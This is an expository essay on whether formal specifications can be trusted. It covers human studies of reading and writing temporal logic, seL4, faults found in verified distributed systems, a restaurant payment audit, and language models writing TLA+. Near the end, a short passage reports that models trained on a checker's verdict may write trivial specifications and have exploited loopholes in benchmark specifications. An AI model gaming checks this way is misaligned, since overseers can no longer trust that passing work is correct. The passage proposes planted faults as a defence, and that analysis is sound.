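Solvers and human readers find different problems hard. The earthquake trees are too large for a person to read, but a solver handles them easily. However, VoTE took up to 2.4 hours to prove that boosted classifiers for the collision problem always return probabilities between 0 and 1, and it couldn't prove this for the digit classifiers. A person can see that it's true by reading only the last step of these classifiers, which turns each score into a positive number and divides it by the total, however many trees come before it.

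## Whether people can write and read the specifications

Someone has to decide what to prove and state it formally, and someone has to read that statement and judge whether it is what they wanted. If people do this badly, proving properties only moves the reading problem from a long text to a shorter one. The CLEVER team was careful and still got half of its specifications wrong.

Researchers have often assumed that people can read formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe such specifications as interpretable by people. None of the 25 tested this on anyone but its own authors. Siu and colleagues then tested whether other people could interpret such specifications.

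### Judging rules for a capture-the-flag robot

The experiment had 62 adult participants, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and others from research groups that work on formal methods. Each question showed a grid with the starting positions for a game of capture the flag, and a rule that the blue team's plans had to obey. To win, the blue team had to bring the flag home without running into any of the red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rule wins, no plan can obey the rule, or some plans obey the rule and still lose.

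The rules use signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. $G_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment from a to b", and $F_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment from a to b". A made-up rule for a single robot might be

$$F_{[0,10]}\,\text{flag} \;\wedge\; F_{[11,20]}\,\text{home} \;\wedge\; G_{[0,20]}\,\neg\text{red}$$

The rule requires the robot to reach the flag by step 10, be at home at some step from 11 to 20, and never enter a red agent's square. If the robot starts at home, six moves from the flag, every plan that obeys the rule wins, because the robot comes home after reaching the flag. If the first time limit were 4, no plan could obey the rule, because the robot could not reach the flag in time.

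The third answer is the hardest to spot. If the second time window started at step 0 instead of step 11, the robot would satisfy that part of the rule before it moved, because it starts at home. It could then walk to the flag and stay there. The altered rule still permits every winning plan that the original permits, so someone who looks for a winning plan will find one and may stop looking.

The rules in the experiment had 17 to 49 symbols. Participants saw each one as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Participants received $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer received another $25.

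On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent. Random guessing would get a third right, and answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 per cent, because half of the 60 cases were valid. Participants also leaned towards "valid", and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that permitted a loss. In a safety check, this is the more dangerous way to be wrong, because the reader approves a specification that allows the failure.

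Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would be perfect). The 13 most familiar were also very confident, about equally so whether right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

Siu and colleagues detected no effect of format or complexity on participants' scores. Participants preferred the English text but did no better with it. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because scores varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. There was also a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex rules.

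### Reading a rule and working out what it permits

Siu and colleagues conclude that formal specifications are not inherently interpretable enough to help people validate a system. But the task may have tested more than reading. A participant might understand every symbol of the altered robot rule and still not think of the robot that stays at the flag. Translating the symbols into English made no measurable difference, which fits this explanation.

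Anyone who approves a specification has to judge whether it permits any behaviour they would find unacceptable. They could paraphrase every line and still miss such behaviour, because it may only become apparent when they work out what the lines permit together.

A solver could have answered every question in the experiment, because winning has a precise definition and the solver could search for a plan that obeys the rule and loses. But someone has to write that definition, and people then have to approve it instead. Only a person can check whether the definition matches what they want, because a solver can compare it only with other formal statements.

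The 45 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to simpler specifications or to trained reviewers. The participants were new to the task, most had little background in logic, and little depended on their answers. Kumar's groundwater rule is a single "if ... then" statement about one site, and it doesn't involve time.

People learning a formal notation sometimes misread even a single "if ... then" statement. *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) reports a test of 25 students in the last third of a course on Z, a notation that describes software with sets and logic. The students correctly answered 89 per cent of questions about the meaning of symbols, 83 per cent of those about a single implication, and 66 per cent of those about an implication that contained another.

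The students did worst, at 63 per cent, on operations whose description was incomplete. In one question, the precondition of an operation for adding an item didn't cover every situation. If nobody reads the artifact, whoever reads the specification has to notice what it leaves out, and these students were taking a course that taught them to read such specifications.

Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested whether people reasoning about Z make the mistakes psychologists have found in everyday reasoning. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, trained computer scientists made them. One of these mistakes is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the same words as the rule. For example, to look for violations of the rule "if groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model predicts no spreading", one should examine the sites with deep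 groundwater and the sites where the model predicts spreading. A person with matching bias would examine the sites where it predicts no spreading, none of which can break the rule.

Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Vinter's participants also reverted to informal reasoning when a specification referred to things in the real world, as almost every useful specification does.

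### Translating English into logic

Writing a specification seems to be harder than reading one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL without numerical time limits. They began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a conference-style talk, and neither the roboticist nor an audience that partly knew the logic noticed. Over two years they ran surveys with 90, 57 and 11 students and 29 researchers. They asked people to translate formulas into English, translate English into formulas, and decide whether a given sequence of states satisfies a formula. People made the most errors when translating English into LTL, and the researchers' errors were similar to the students'.

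Participants often left out the operators $F$ and $G$ or added them where they didn't belong. Suppose a control panel has a red light. The formula "Red" means only that the light is on at the first moment, while $G(\text{Red})$ means that it is always on. A panel whose light goes off after a second satisfies "Red" but violates $G(\text{Red})$.

English can also be more ambiguous than logic. One of the survey's sentences asks for $x_2$ to be always true if $x_1$ is ever true. The literal translation is $F(x_1) \rightarrow G(x_2)$. If $x_1$ means "the alarm rings" and $x_2$ means "the exit is unlocked", this formula requires the exit to be unlocked from the start, even if the alarm doesn't ring until the evening. To require instead that the exit unlock when the alarm rings and stay unlocked, the formula would have to be $G(x_1 \rightarrow G(x_2))$. Both are reasonable readings of the English,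 and a verifier checks whichever one it is given.

### The specification of an operating-system kernel

A specification that covers everything a program does is much longer than a rule for a robot. The seL4 kernel, whose proof took 20 person-years, had these parts when the proof was first completed:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification (what the kernel does) | 4,900 |
| C code | 8,700 |
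| Proof | 200,000 |

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, which nobody needs to read because a proof checker checks them. At the same number of lines per page, the specification would fill about 86 pages and the C code about 150. Reading the specification instead of the code saves even more if both are in the same notation, because the translated code is three times as long as the specification.

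Proof therefore reduces the reading by a factor of two or three, which is useful but far less than one might expect from the four earthquake rules. Those rules fit into a small table, whereas the model has 2,380 leaves, but they barely constrain its predictions at most sites. Other short specifications have the same limitation, and a specification that covers all of a model's behaviour can be as long as a book.

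The seL4 team wrote the abstract specification in about four person-months, a small part of the total effort. While proving that an independent, more detailed description of the kernel agreed with it, they made about 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the detailed description. Roughly half of the changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design that the writers had overlooked, such as missing checks on user-supplied input, and the rest made the proof easier.

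A specification can also be easy to read because it requires little. The kernel's scheduler chooses which waiting program runs next. The abstract specification describes the scheduler in five lines, which allow it to pick any program that is ready to run, or to idle. A scheduler that always idled would satisfy those lines. The real kernel doesn't do this, because the more detailed description requires it to follow priorities, but someone who read only the abstract specification wouldn't know that.

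### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree despite crashes and lost messages. The researchers read the code, tested it under bad network and disk conditions, and found 16 faults.

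None of the 16 faults was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol faults for more than eight months. By comparison, users and developers had reported 12 protocol faults in a single year in four widely used systems without proofs. The proofs therefore seem to have prevented faults in the parts of the systems they covered.

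Eleven faults came from what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, a small amount of mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer, for example, erased the old saved copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's accepted duplicate messages, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer value. In both systems the proof assumed that this code behaved better than it did. These faults are therefore also false assumptions about the verified part's environment, which belong to its specification.

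Another three faults were in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's tools reported any program as verified if the solver crashed, and IronFleet's copy of the solver did crash because it came with incompatible libraries.

The remaining two faults were in the properties. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. If a client asks to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the message twice, the counter should go up by only 1. IronFleet's code did prevent duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of the property didn't include this requirement, and they added a comment saying so.

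The other faulty property was in a sample program for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". Another user reads the post and, if it contains "Uploaded", fetches the photo. The program then checked that the post wasn't empty, when it should have checked that the photo wasn't missing. The check could never fail, because the program reached it only if the post contained "Uploaded".

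Fonseca and colleagues explain why such gaps don't always do harm. A verified program misbehaves only if its code has a fault and a gap in the specification or verifier lets that fault through. IronFleet's programmers knew that duplicates were a problem and handled them although no proof required it. This protection may be weaker when a language model writes code until the verifier accepts it, because the code only has to meet the specification. Some protection remains, though, since most of the programs that passed their tests in Vempaty and colleagues' experiments had specifications too poor to guarantee that they would pass.

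### Ways for a specification to be wrong

The rule for the capture-the-flag robot can illustrate five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Change to the rule or its assumptions | What now passes |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The robot may be at home at any step from 0 to 20 | A robot that stays at the flag |
| Vacuous | "If the robot is on two squares at once, it must go home" replaces the whole rule | Any robot |
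| Wrong threshold | The robot has until step 200 to come home, in a game of 20 steps | A robot that comes home after the game |
| Wrong environment | The proof assumes that red agents stand still, but they move | A robot that a red agent catches |
| Silent | Nobody mentions other blue robots | A robot that knocks over a teammate |

IronFleet's missing requirement made its specification too weak, and Chapar's check was vacuous. Wrong thresholds are hard to find by reading, because a wrong number often looks as plausible as the right one. In one rule that Siu and colleagues quote, which a program learned from data, a quantity $z$ must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. If someone had miscopied 1.69 as 1.96, the formula would not look odd. A defensible threshold can still reduce accuracy, as in the earthquake rules.

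A restaurant's payment system provides examples of the other two faults. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines the software that Dubray wrote for his own restaurant, with Claude models writing the payment code. The cash register, the card terminal and an outside payment company have to agree on whether a customer has paid. One of the properties is that no charge gets lost. If the company has taken the money but the register shows the sale as declined or cancelled, a record must exist from which the restaurant can recover the payment.

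Dubray checked this with TLC, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The property held in a basic model that included lost messages, repeated requests and customers who tap their card just as staff cancel the sale. Dubray then added five further kinds of failure or unlucky timing, one at a time. Each addition broke one of the properties, and the audit found seven gaps in total. The most serious arises when staff cancel a sale while the request to create the charge is still on its way. The register shows the sale as cancelled, but the terminal can still accept the customer's card.

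Most of these checks explored about a hundred states or fewer and took less than a second. The hard part was describing the payment company's service correctly. Dubray's tests used a program that imitates that service. When the register sends the same request twice, the real service refuses the second one and includes a link to the original payment. The register's code looked for the payment's number in a different part of the reply, and the imitation put it there, so no test exposed the mistake. A single request to the payment company's own test service revealed that a whole set of recovery steps could never run in practice.

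The specification also had no property about who may give refunds, so no solver could have found the problem with an early repair. The repair made the register refund some charges automatically, and the checks did not flag this. But the register has no refund permissions for individual employees, so the repair would have allowed every employee to trigger refunds. Dubray knew this from owning the restaurant and removed the refunds.

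### Testing a specification before trusting it

Some faults are easy to test for. One can check whether an "if ... then" rule is vacuous by replacing its conclusion with something false and running the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, no case meets the rule's condition. This test shows that the rule about a robot on two squares at once is vacuous.

Chapar's check would pass the test, because a post can contain "Uploaded". Finding that fault requires asking instead whether the check would succeed whatever the server returned. Fonseca and colleagues applied the same idea to verification tools. They gave the tools tasks that should fail, and so found the fault that made IronFleet's tool accept everything after a crash.

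Planting faults in a correct program and checking whether the verifier rejects it can reveal specifications that are too weak. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of code in functions that the developer selects. To produce a version that no longer removed duplicates but still passed verification, it needed an average of 18 attempts in one function of IronFleet, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. The longer searches take a lot of computation because each attempt requires another run of the verifier. A person must also interpret each change that passes, since it may reveal a missing requirement or may have removed something that nobody needs, such as a log message.

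Planted faults can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both the specification and the program. If the restaurant's code has no rule about refunds, there is no rule to disable. Planted faults work best when an experienced programmer has covered more requirements in the code than in the specification.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs next to a specification. For the altered robot rule, a solver could produce one run in which the robot brings the flag home and another in which it stays at the flag. A person who sees the second run would probably object immediately, without having to imagine that case themselves. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is right, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a particular one is.

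They tested neither suggestion, and the evidence for examples is indirect. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found that Greenman's participants judged single sequences of states more accurately than Siu's had judged whole rules. However, Greenman's participants had learned LTL and had only two answers to choose from instead of three. They, too, had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with ones that satisfied it.

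The main difficulty is choosing the examples, because even the small robot rule permits a huge number of runs, and most of them look fine. Having two versions of a rule makes the choice easier, because the solver can look for a run that one permits and the other forbids. For the original and altered robot rules, the flag doesn't get home within 20 steps in any such run. But someone first has to write a second version that differs in the right place.

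### Comparing a specification with recorded behaviour

If a system already runs, its recorded behaviour can be used to test a specification of it. This suits specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. *Specula* (2026) explains that such a specification consists of a model of how the system behaves and invariants that define what counts as correct. Specula uses language models to derive both from the system's code. It then records real runs of the system and checks whether the model allows each one. If the model doesn't allow a recorded run, it doesn't match the code.

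Dubray graded seven language models in a similar way. He collected 101 recorded steps of the payment software, each containing the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards. The models received the source code and wrote specifications of how the software moves from one state to the next. A specification passed a step if it produced exactly the recorded result.

When the specification was a plain JavaScript function, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed every step in all five attempts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 95.8 per cent on average. When the specification had to follow the conventions of a particular programming library, Haiku passed none. Its specifications never ran, because it had copied the style of the restaurant's code instead of following the instructions. Most of their logic was right, so a person who read one might well have approved it.

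Dubray also planted faults to test the recordings. He removed two special rules from a correct specification, one at a time, and each time only the three steps that depended on the missing rule failed. This shows that the test can detect those two omissions, but not that the recordings cover everything the software might do.

A perfect score means only that the specification agrees with the software, including its mistakes. In two of the recorded scenarios, the register took $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked it as paid, and a specification had to reproduce this to get full marks. Recorded behaviour can test the model of the system but not the invariants, because it doesn't show what the register should have done. Dubray's recordings also came from the imitation of the payment company, so they contained the same misunderstanding as the code.

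### Turning stated intent into formal terms

Language models might also help people write the invariants from plain-language descriptions, but they are still unreliable for TLA+. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications from descriptions and used a checker to test whether the results had the required properties. The best model was correct 16 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent when it was also given the names to use in the specification's interface. Models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, so the fact that a specification runs is weak evidence that it matches the description.

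These results are worse than the best scores on CLEVER and VeriContest, where models specify single functions. A TLA+ specification describes a whole system over time, and *TLA-Prover* (2026) notes that the language is rare in the public code models learn from. Writing a specification from a short description is also much harder than working from existing code, as Dubray's models did, because the description leaves open many cases that code would settle. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) draws this distinction when it points out that an earlier benchmark, SysMoBench, compares generated specifications with source code.

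A model trained on the checker's verdict may learn to write specifications with trivial properties, because these pass easily. Models have exploited loopholes in benchmark specifications in much the same way. *TLA-Prover*, which trains a fairly small open model for this task, recommends planting faults in the system as a safeguard. A trivial specification can then be detected because it accepts the faulty system too.

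Another approach is to write fewer specifications and reuse them more. AWS already does this by giving customers ready-made questions about public access. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, in Communications of the ACM, proposes shared specifications for basic components such as processors, databases and operating systems. It estimates that eight to ten of these, designed to fit together, would take 100 to 120 person-years. It also claims, without giving figures, that errors are at least as common in specifications as in code.

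Sharing specifications would spread the work of careful review over many users. A gap like IronFleet's would also be more likely to be found, because developers who relied on the missing guarantee would run into it. Sharing suits components that everyone uses in the same way. A shared specification of a payment service could have described the reply that Dubray's code misread, but Dubray would still have had to specify who may give refunds in his restaurant.
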